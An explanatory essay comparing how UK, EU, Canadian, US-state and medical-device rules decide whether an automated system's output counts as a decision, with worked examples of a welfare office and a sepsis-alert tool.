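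Some automatic outcomes don't count as decisions by a system. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, so the machine only applies the shop's rule. The same reasoning wouldn't cover a welfare office that stops payments to everyone with a fraud score above 70, because the system evaluated each person to produce the score, even though the office chose the cut-off.

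### Drafts and proposals

The ICO's guidance was still a draft when the ICO updated it on 31 March 2026. The statutory code of practice the ICO is preparing could also change the details. But the definition in Article 22A is already law and doesn't depend on either document.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal also states that an organisation may do so even if a human could have made the decision. This would mainly help companies that rely on the contract exception, since a driver could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary because an employee could have made the decision.

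The proposal has not become law, so the existing Article 22 applies for now. It belongs to a separate part of the Digital Omnibus from the AI Act amendments, which have already passed. In February 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from that draft, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council was still working on the reform in June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised it for leaving too much to regulators' interpretation. In August, PPC Land still described the law as unsettled.

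### Designs C, D and E

Under data protection law, two cases from the same design can have different results.

| Design | What happened in the case | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| C | An officer read the file and weighed the fraud score | Generally no |
| C | Payments stopped automatically because the score was above 70 | Yes, as regards the stop |
| D | An officer checked the file and signed the refusal | No |
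| D | An officer signed without opening the file | Probably |
| E | An officer read the file within 24 hours and let the refusal go out | Probably not, if the office can show it |
| E | Nobody opened the file in time | Yes |

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score in design C could itself count as a decision if officers nearly always refuse people with high scores. The argument is strongest if an outside company calculates the score and keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did. If the office runs the software itself, the gap in protection is smaller because an applicant can ask one organisation about both the score and the refusal.

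An automatic stop on payments more clearly counts as an automated decision, even if an investigator reads the file a week later. The ICO says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision, and the AP took the same view of Uber's temporary suspensions. If a high score only sends the file to an investigator and payments continue, the effect is probably too small to be significant. A new applicant who has to wait several weeks for a first payment would have a better argument that the effect is significant.

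Whether a decision under Design D is automated depends on what the officer did with the file. An officer who signs eighty refusals in a day can't have considered the relevant data for most of them. Those decisions would probably fail the ICO's criteria, and the officer may also have neglected an official's separate duty to inquire into the facts. If the same officer had opened the warehouse worker's file that afternoon and found the payslip, that decision would have had meaningful human involvement.

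Design E may satisfy the timing rule because its 24-hour window comes before the refusal takes effect. An officer who studies the file and decides not to object may have taken part in the decision, although the office would need a record of it. Refusals that no officer reads in time are solely automated. Those applicants can appeal to an officer afterwards, which is a safeguard but doesn't count as involvement in the original decision. An EU office would need a law that authorises these refusals, while a British office could issue them if it provided the safeguards and met the conditions for any sensitive data.

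### The reward for proving involvement

If an office can prove that a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, it does not need an exception under Article 22, and the applicant loses the safeguards for automated decisions. In the Netherlands, the applicant also loses the right to an explanation of the system's logic, because the Amsterdam appeal court, as Metikoš reports, limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial supporting role in a decision that a person makes.

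In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, a taxi app similar to Uber, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. In a separate ruling that month, the same court found no unlawful automated decision in Uber's case because two employees had to agree. Their involvement therefore helped Uber before the appeal, even though the drivers couldn't examine their work.

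Part of this incentive is good, because it gives organisations a reason to employ people who read files. An officer who finds the payslip before the refusal goes out helps the applicant more than a right to complain later would. The applicant also benefits even if she doesn't know her rights. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five people didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

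Evidence of involvement can take less time to produce than involvement itself. The office could make its officers keep each file open for two minutes and pick a reason from a menu before they sign. This would take about 1,700 hours a year, a fifth of the time needed to read each file for ten minutes. The log would look the same whether or not an officer had studied the payslip. A court that wants more than a log could ask how often officers had overruled the system and what in the file had led them to do so.

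The incentive also puts offices that are honest about automation at a disadvantage. An office that admits its refusals are automatic has to find a legal basis and explain its system. If it instead has officers sign the same refusals unread, it can claim that these requirements don't apply, and will often succeed unless an applicant or a regulator challenges it.

The law could reduce this incentive by giving people some of the safeguards even when a human took part in the decision. Austria's data protection authority did so in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a system's logic although the decision wasn't fully automated. Metikoš prefers that reading to the Amsterdam court's. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this too, by letting people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain significant decisions, including those made by a person. The warehouse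 worker could use this right under design D to learn that the software had recommended refusal. She couldn't use it under design B if the summariser was exempt from the high-risk category, even though the summary had left out her payslip.

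## Canadian and American tests of how much the output counts

Canada's federal government scores each automated system, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive therefore still applies when an official signs off on the final decision.

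The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Its examples include systems that estimate the probability of fraud, recommend approving or denying a benefit, or summarise a client's information for an officer who determines eligibility. These examples cover designs B to E of the welfare office, including the summariser, which is hard to classify under the EU AI Act. Design A is less clear. The guide treats providing information to an officer as partial automation, so a cautious department would apply the directive to a legal search tool that officers use while deciding cases.

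The directive doesn't cover software that only calculates or that applies clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. A simple wage formula is therefore outside the directive, and probably outside the AI Act too.

About 97 federal institutions must comply for systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The tax agency is exempt. Unemployment benefit is a federal programme in Canada, so the welfare office in the example would be part of a federal department.

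### How answers become a level

A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before the system goes live. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The questions about data carry the most risk points (55), slightly more than those about the impact on people (52).

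The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Must a person make the final decision? | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Reversible and brief | No | None |
| II | 26 to 50% | Likely reversible, short-term | No | None |
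| III | 51 to 75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Yes | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76 to 100% | Irreversible, perpetual | Yes | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the 2023 version of the directive. The Government of Canada amended it in June 2025, but the main changes it lists in *Progress on AI in government* concern transparency, senior accountability, testing and consistency with other policies, not who makes the final decision.

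A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction, and there is no partial deduction below that. This cutoff matters most near the boundary between Levels II and III. A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, so a person must make the final decision. After the deduction, the score is about 81, or 48%, and the system may decide alone.

Departments earn some mitigation points for their human oversight arrangements. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about logging overrides and training staff to recognise automation bias. Good oversight arrangements can therefore help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision. The European Commission avoids this problem by disregarding human review when it classifies a system.

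The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which rewards ignorance. Requiring the highest score instead would give them a reason to find out.

### A real tool for unemployment benefits

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department scored one of its systems. The department has to recalculate a claim when it receives new information, which creates about 300,000 work items a year. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the files with no predicted change so that officers could concentrate on the others.

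The model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Data questions accounted for 18 points, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources. Only two points came from partial automation. The department answered that its clients weren't particularly vulnerable and that the decisions would have little to no impact on their economic interests.

These answers seem generous. The department says the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that the worst case is wrongly closing the file of someone who is owed more money. Staff check some closed files at random and will recalculate a claim if the client asks, but a client who doesn't know about an underpayment has little reason to ask.

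The model effectively decides the files that nobody checks, much as the ranking tool does for the 280 job applications that nobody opens. The department described the whole system as partially automated because it supports officers, but that description fits only the files officers still see.

### Scoring design D

The assessment tool's page gives the maximum points for each area but not for each answer, so any score for design D is an estimate. The estimate below starts with the recalculation model's 30 points, which came from an older version of the questionnaire, and changes the answers that would differ for design D. It assumes one point for each step up a four-step scale, such as from little impact to moderate impact, and three points for each additional yes-or-no risk.

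| Answer for design D | Points |
|---|---|
| Same answers as the recalculation model | 30 |
| A refusal is likely reversible, and its effects last for months | +2 |
| Moderate impact on rights, dignity and health | +3 |
| High impact on economic interests | +2 |
| The system makes assessments that require judgement | +3 |
| The programme serves disadvantaged groups | +3 |
| The algorithm is difficult to explain | +3 |
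| The system analyses unstructured documents | +3 |
| Total | 49 |

Design D scores 49 points, or 29% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. Canada's directive would therefore not require an officer to sign the refusal, although other law might.

The total already includes two points for partial automation. If the office answered that the system was fully automated, and that answer were worth four points, the score would be 51, or 30%. Even if it were worth 12 points, the score would be 59, or 35%, still well within Level II. Design D would need about 37 more points than it has now to reach Level III.

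Answering that the system only assists can still change the level when the score is close to a boundary. Suppose the office earns the mitigation deduction. Design D then scores about 41.7 points, or 24.6%, as an assisting tool and falls to Level I. As a fully automated system with four points for automation, it scores about 43.4, or 25.7%, which rounds up to Level II. At Level I, the office would avoid an expert review and wouldn't have to post a notice telling applicants about the system.

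It seems right that promising a reviewer makes so little difference to the score, but it is harder to defend how little the harm to the applicant matters. If the office answered that a wrongful refusal had a very high impact on a person's rights, dignity, health and finances, design D would gain only seven more points and stay at Level II with 33%. The current weights may differ from these estimates, but the whole impact area provides less than a third of the maximum score, so a system also needs high scores in several other areas before the directive requires a human decision.

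Requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't ensure that the decision is independent. *Uses of technology across the department*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a tool that automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications. An officer then assesses whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. Peer reviewers of a similar model for work permits warned IRCC that officers who know about the positive assessment may check the rest of the application less strictly. As a quality check, the department reviews random samples by hand twice a week, which could reveal less strict checking if the people doing the reviews don't know what the model concluded.

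### "Principal basis" in federal agencies

The main American rules have no comparable score. They cover a system only if its output plays a large enough part in the decision, and the wording of that threshold differs from rule to rule.

The US test for federal agencies is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place.

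Human oversight doesn't exempt a use from this definition. The agency has to consider how much the decision rests on the output, whether or not an officer signs the decision. In design D, a recommendation that officers normally follow would probably be a principal basis for the decision. It is less certain that the fraud score in design C would be, especially if an officer uses it only to decide which files to read closely.

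The memorandum doesn't define "principal basis", and its use of "a" rather than "the" suggests that a decision could have more than one. If an officer refuses a claim because of a fraud score and a missing payslip, both could be principal bases. If the score only prompted the officer to look for the payslip, the agency could argue that the missing payslip was the sole basis. That argument would be weak if officers never check for missing payslips in files with low scores.

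To limit such arguments, the memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including some decisions about federal benefits. An agency can still conclude that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, and it has some interest in doing so because it wants to use the system.

### Colorado's "substantial factor" and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI act had a lower threshold. It covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or an essential government service. A factor counted as substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome.

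Design C would have met this definition even if the officer was careful. If a fraud score of 78 could have moved a decision towards refusal, the score was a substantial factor even when the officer granted the benefit. The act had exemptions similar to those in the EU AI Act, covering some narrow procedural tasks and some software that looked for patterns in completed decisions.

The 2024 act never took effect. The legislature had already postponed it to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by Elon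 Musk's xAI delays it.

According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law removes the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law relies mostly on telling people about automated systems and giving them rights after a bad outcome.

It also replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which is close to the phrase used in the EU AI Act's exceptions. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes this as a more than trivial effect on the outcome. Ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying can all have such an effect, as can noticeably changing how someone makes the decision. The law covers public benefits, so it could apply to designs C, D and E. Design B might also be covered if officers decide differently because they read a summary instead of the file.

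If the warehouse worker lived in Colorado, the office would have to notify her before using the system. After refusing her, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. It would also have to tell her how to request a meaningful human review. She could also correct inaccurate personal data, although her tax record might be accurate and the system might have misread it.

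This gives her some of the protection she would lose under the GDPR once an officer took part in the decision.

The threshold for more than trivial influence is still in dispute. 葉 reports that the attorney general's office proposed a lower and a higher threshold in August and asked for comments. The office's interim draft of 6 October included a presumption of material influence and a rule on trivial, or "de minimis", factors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

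A presumption makes sense because the office knows how its officers use the score and the applicant doesn't. If the office had to show that the score had only a trivial effect, it would need records of officers' decisions with and without the score. Without a presumption, the regulator would have to obtain those records first.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the law's disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The law already gives organisations 60 days to correct any violation that wasn't intentional or repeated, though only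 until 2030, and individuals can't sue under it.

### California's "substantially replace"

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They define "substantially replaces" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

Human involvement counts under the regulations only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations would therefore still cover software whose recommendations an officer signs without reading. These conditions resemble the UK regulator's criteria for meaningful human involvement.

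A tool can strongly influence decisions and still fall outside the California rules. If a bank employee analyses the tool's recommendation and the rest of the file, the tool hasn't substantially replaced the employee, even if the employee follows the recommendation 98% of the time. An earlier draft included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, so it would have covered this case if the output was a key factor in the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that phrase before it adopted the regulations in 2025.

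California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" and notes that California's rules apply only to certain businesses. The California rules therefore don't cover the welfare office, whichever design it uses.

The regulations can cover employers, though. If a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that a tool ranks highest out of 300, the tool seems to have replaced human decision-making for the other 280, even if the recruiter analyses the 20 carefully.

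### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the previous year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The city's rules define the whole phrase more narrowly than the word "assist" suggests. An employer's use of a score, ranking or similar output meets the definition only if the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

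An employer can therefore use a score to help with every hiring decision without being covered by the law, provided that another criterion counts at least as much and the employer doesn't use the score to overrule anyone. Unlike California's rules, the city's definition doesn't require the recruiter to be able to interpret the score or to spend any time on the other criteria.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the disclosures the law requires from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

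Many employers may have broken the law, or they may have used no hiring algorithms or decided that theirs were out of scope. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an applicant who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 employers out of 391 that published audits could be all of those with covered tools, or only a tenth of them if 180 employers had such tools.

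The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They typically report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that an employer with a worse result would have a good reason to reconsider whether its tool was in scope.

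A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, gives more support to the first explanation. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also found that the agency had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, and that the city's information line misdirected three quarters of their test calls on the subject.

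The city found one case where the auditors found 17, so it missed apparent violations, and the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. But the auditors called the 17 cases potential violations, and the results for 32 companies don't give a citywide rate. An employer could still argue that its recruiters gave the tool's output less weight than an interview, and to test that, the city would need to see how the recruiters made their decisions.

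Both explanations are probably true of some employers. The city could tell which applies to each employer by requiring every employer that uses a hiring algorithm to publish either an audit or its reason for not needing one. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers to register systems they have classified as exempt. Some employers would still give bad reasons, but applicants and regulators would know which ones to challenge.

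### When the score is one factor among several

Suppose an employer rates candidates on an interview, their experience, their references and an AI tool's score, each with a weight of 25%. Under New York City's rules, the tool isn't covered, because its score doesn't count for more than any other criterion. If the employer raises the score's weight to 28% and lowers the others to 24% each, the tool is covered.

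A factor's weight can be a poor measure of its influence. If the candidates' ratings for the interview, experience and references all fall between 70 and 74, while the AI scores range from 30 to 90, equal weights let the three human ratings together separate two candidates by at most three points. The AI score can separate them by up to fifteen, so it largely determines who gets the job. The tool is still outside the New York rules, because the employer gave all four factors the same weight.

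The fraud score in design C raises the same problem when an officer considers it alongside the application form, the tax record and a conversation with the applicant. The table shows how each wording would apply to that score and to the recommendation in design D if the rule covered the welfare office.

| Wording | Fraud score, one of several factors | Recommendation an officer studies | Recommendation an officer signs unread |
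|---|---|---|---|
| "Assists or replaces" (Canada) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Principal basis" (US federal agencies) | Only if the decision mainly rests on it | Depends on its weight | Covered |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024, never in effect) | Covered if it could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, from 2027) | Covered unless its effect is trivial | Covered unless its effect is trivial | Covered |
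| "Substantially replace" (California, from 2027) | Not covered if the officer properly reviews the case | Not covered | Covered |
| "Substantially assist or replace" (New York City) | Only if it has the most weight or overrules other factors | Only if it has the most weight or overrules other factors | Covered |

All six wordings cover the unread recommendation in principle. They differ most over the score, where an organisation can also most easily avoid the rules by changing how it describes its practice. For example, a manager can reduce the official weight of a fraud score from 30% to 20% without changing how suspicious officers become when they see it.

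A regulator could measure the influence more directly by giving the same files to two groups of officers, one with the fraud score and one without. If the officers who see the score refuse 150 of 1,000 applicants and the others refuse 100, the score changes the outcome for at least 50 people, whatever weight the office assigns to it. That would be strong evidence under either of Colorado's wordings, but it wouldn't bring the score within California's definition, because an officer can be influenced by the score and still analyse the case properly.

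## Software that informs a doctor's decision

Medical regulators graded software by its influence on decisions well before general AI laws did. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a scheme for this in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scheme covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease. It isn't law, but American guidance refers to it and the European Commission wants to write its terms into EU law.

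### Inform, drive, and treat or diagnose

The scheme combines the significance of the software's output for the decision with the seriousness of the patient's condition. Significance has three levels.

Software *informs* clinical management if its output "will not trigger an immediate or near term action". The software may list options for preventing, diagnosing, treating or mitigating a disease, or bring together relevant clinical information.

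Software *drives* clinical management if its output helps "guide next diagnostics or next treatment interventions". It may support the safe and effective use of a medicine or device, help predict a disease or make a definitive diagnosis, sort patients by urgency, or identify early signs of disease.

Software *treats or diagnoses* if people will use its output for an immediate or near-term action, either to provide therapy or to diagnose, screen for or detect a disease.

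A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. It is serious if accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important for preventing irreversible harm. In serious conditions, a delay of minutes or hours doesn't normally change the outcome. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

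| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. For example, software that identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a clinician already knows, is in category III.

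The IMDRF's category for a piece of software depends partly on whether a trained reviewer is involved. If lay people use software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical. The IMDRF considers transparency important for safety, but it puts a score with a full explanation in the same category as one without.

The line between informing and driving a decision is hard to draw. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for medical imaging and health IT, points out that software might have to both gather information and offer options to count as informing, or might need to do only one of these. Much software gives a single conclusion, so it would count as driving decisions if both were required. The IMDRF published a follow-on document in 2025 that, according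 to COCIR, relies less on these categories and more on practical control and oversight.

### The American exemption

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device if they can check the basis of its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

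1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

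The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 6 January, with a minor correction on 29 January.

The first two criteria limit what the software can use as input. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The third criterion excludes software for patients and software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgement.

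For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, and the doctor has enough time to consider its suggestions. The tool still fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor can't see which information it used, how independent the validation data were, or which variables influenced the suggestion.

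Human review counts for far more under the exemption than in classification under the AI Act. But the American criteria concern the reviewer the developer has in mind and don't require evidence that doctors in a particular hospital check anything.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* was stricter about software that gives a single answer. Software that gave a risk score or a specific treatment recommendation failed the third criterion, partly because the FDA thought people were more likely to accept a single output without question than one item from a list.

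A specific output still fails that criterion in principle, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This policy can cover software that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, or that predicts the risk of a future heart attack. It doesn't cover software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

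The change is sensible when there is only one right answer, because adding two bad options to the list wouldn't help a doctor. But the software itself may rule out the alternatives. The FDA would let a diagnostic tool show a single diagnosis when others are "highly improbable". If the tool wrongly dismisses the correct diagnosis, the doctor sees only one answer when a list would have been most useful.

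The FDA also removed time pressure from its reading of the third criterion but kept it under the fourth, so urgent tools remain devices. Regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson had criticized the 2022 version for adding a test of "time-critical decision making" that he said wasn't in the statute, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. His objection is weaker against the new version because the statute does require that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which takes time.

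In the revision, the FDA also asks for less detail about how a tool works. In 2022, it asked for a summary of the algorithm's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, detailed enough for the intended user, which *could* include the logic or methods.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which it calls unusual for changes that were more than minor. A day later, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

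### Europe's Rule 11

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts medical device software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

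Manufacturers can certify class I devices themselves, but higher classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. Needing that assessment can also make the software high-risk under the AI Act's separate route for products. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current rule leaves virtually no medical device software in class I.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would rewrite the rule. A Commission official told an audience that the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high ones, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports. The new text uses the IMDRF's terms. Read alongside the 2014 matrix, it seems to produce these classes:

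| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

This matches the IMDRF's matrix except for software that informs decisions about a serious condition, which goes up one step.

COCIR reads the proposal more literally and concludes that nothing would remain in class I. The text makes class I the default but puts any output intended for a disease "in a non-serious situation" in class IIa, and the highest applicable class prevails. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. However, Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes the changes as lowering the class of some software.

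The literal reading would make much of the text pointless, because software for a critical condition with a risk of death would already be in class III, and it would rarely matter whether the software drove or informed the decision. The table is therefore probably closer to what the Commission meant, but a manufacturer shouldn't need the 2014 matrix to work that out.

COCIR also objects that manufacturers could lower a product's class by writing "informs" instead of "drives" in its stated purpose. It would replace both terms with a test of whether a health professional oversees the software. Software for critical conditions would be in class IIa with that oversight and class III without it. COCIR argues that authorities can check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and is able to reject it.

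But a manufacturer can write "for use under a doctor's supervision" as easily as "informs". This is why the Commission disregards promises of human review when it classifies Annex III systems under the AI Act. COCIR also represents companies that would benefit from lower risk classes.

The reform isn't law yet. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states adopted their own position on 8 December (TÜV-Verband, *Medizinprodukte*). TÜV-Verband, which represents testing organisations, warns that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for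 AI. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so Rule 11 could change again.

### A sepsis warning in three forms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it needs prompt treatment. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for it in patients' records. One patient is a man with severe asthma. His heart rate, white blood cell count and blood lactate are all high, as they often are in sepsis. But he has no infection. His inhaler can raise his heart rate and lactate, and his steroids can raise his white cell count. Both medicines are on his drug chart, which the tool doesn't read.

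For the same patient, the tool could list his abnormal values beside the normal ranges, show a sepsis risk of 82%, or tell the doctor to start antibiotics.

Sepsis is a critical condition under the IMDRF scheme. The list only gathers information, so it informs the decision and belongs in category II. The score identifies early signs of a disease, so it drives the decision and belongs in category III. The instruction calls for immediate treatment, so it is probably in category IV, like the IMDRF's example of software that analyses scans for treatment decisions in acute stroke. The score arguably belongs there too, since a doctor who sees 82% is also likely to act at once.

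The FDA would probably exempt the list if it showed only individual results and the doctor had to open it. One of the FDA's exempt examples is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Either the score or the instruction would make the tool a device, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. The FDA already held this position in 2022, when it surprised some experts, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The FDA's leniency towards software that recommends a single antibiotic doesn't apply here, because treating sepsis is urgent.

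As worded, the current Rule 11 could put all three forms in class III, since a wrong decision about sepsis can kill. EU guidance interprets the rule less strictly, using the IMDRF's terms, which could lower the list to class IIa and the score to class IIb. Software that only displays laboratory results may not be a medical device.

| What the doctor sees | IMDRF | FDA | Rule 11 now | Proposed Rule 11 |
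|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal values | II | Probably exempt | IIa to III, if a device | IIa, if a device |
| Risk score | III | Device | IIb or III | IIb |
| Instruction to start antibiotics | Probably IV | Device | III | III |

The manufacturer could produce all three displays from one model. It could calculate the risk score, hide it, and make the list pop up only for patients who score above 70%. A doctor would soon learn that the list means "possible sepsis". Regulators should treat such a list as an alert, but to do so they would have to look at what triggers it as well as what it contains.

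### When time is short

The American exemption assumes that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will judge it independently. The FDA accepts that this assumption fails in an emergency, because automation bias increases and the doctor is unlikely to have enough time.

Frequent alerts can use up a doctor's time even if each one is easy to check. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, eight of whom have sepsis. A sepsis-detection tool catches six of them but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 392. That makes about 45 alerts, only six of them correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them properly would take seven and a half hours. A doctor who treats every flagged patient will give antibiotics to about 39 people who don't have sepsis, but ignoring alerts may mean missing some of the six who do.

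Regulating the tool as a device can make its advice more reliable, for example by requiring evidence that it catches most cases without too many false alarms. This protects patients, but it doesn't give the doctor any more time or make the doctor more independent of the advice.

The hospital could reasonably tell doctors to start antibiotics first and review the case a few hours later, because an unnecessary first dose usually does less harm than a long delay in treating sepsis. The doctor wouldn't exercise much independent judgement at the start, but would later have time to read the drug chart and decide whether to stop the treatment. This works less well for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as surgery.

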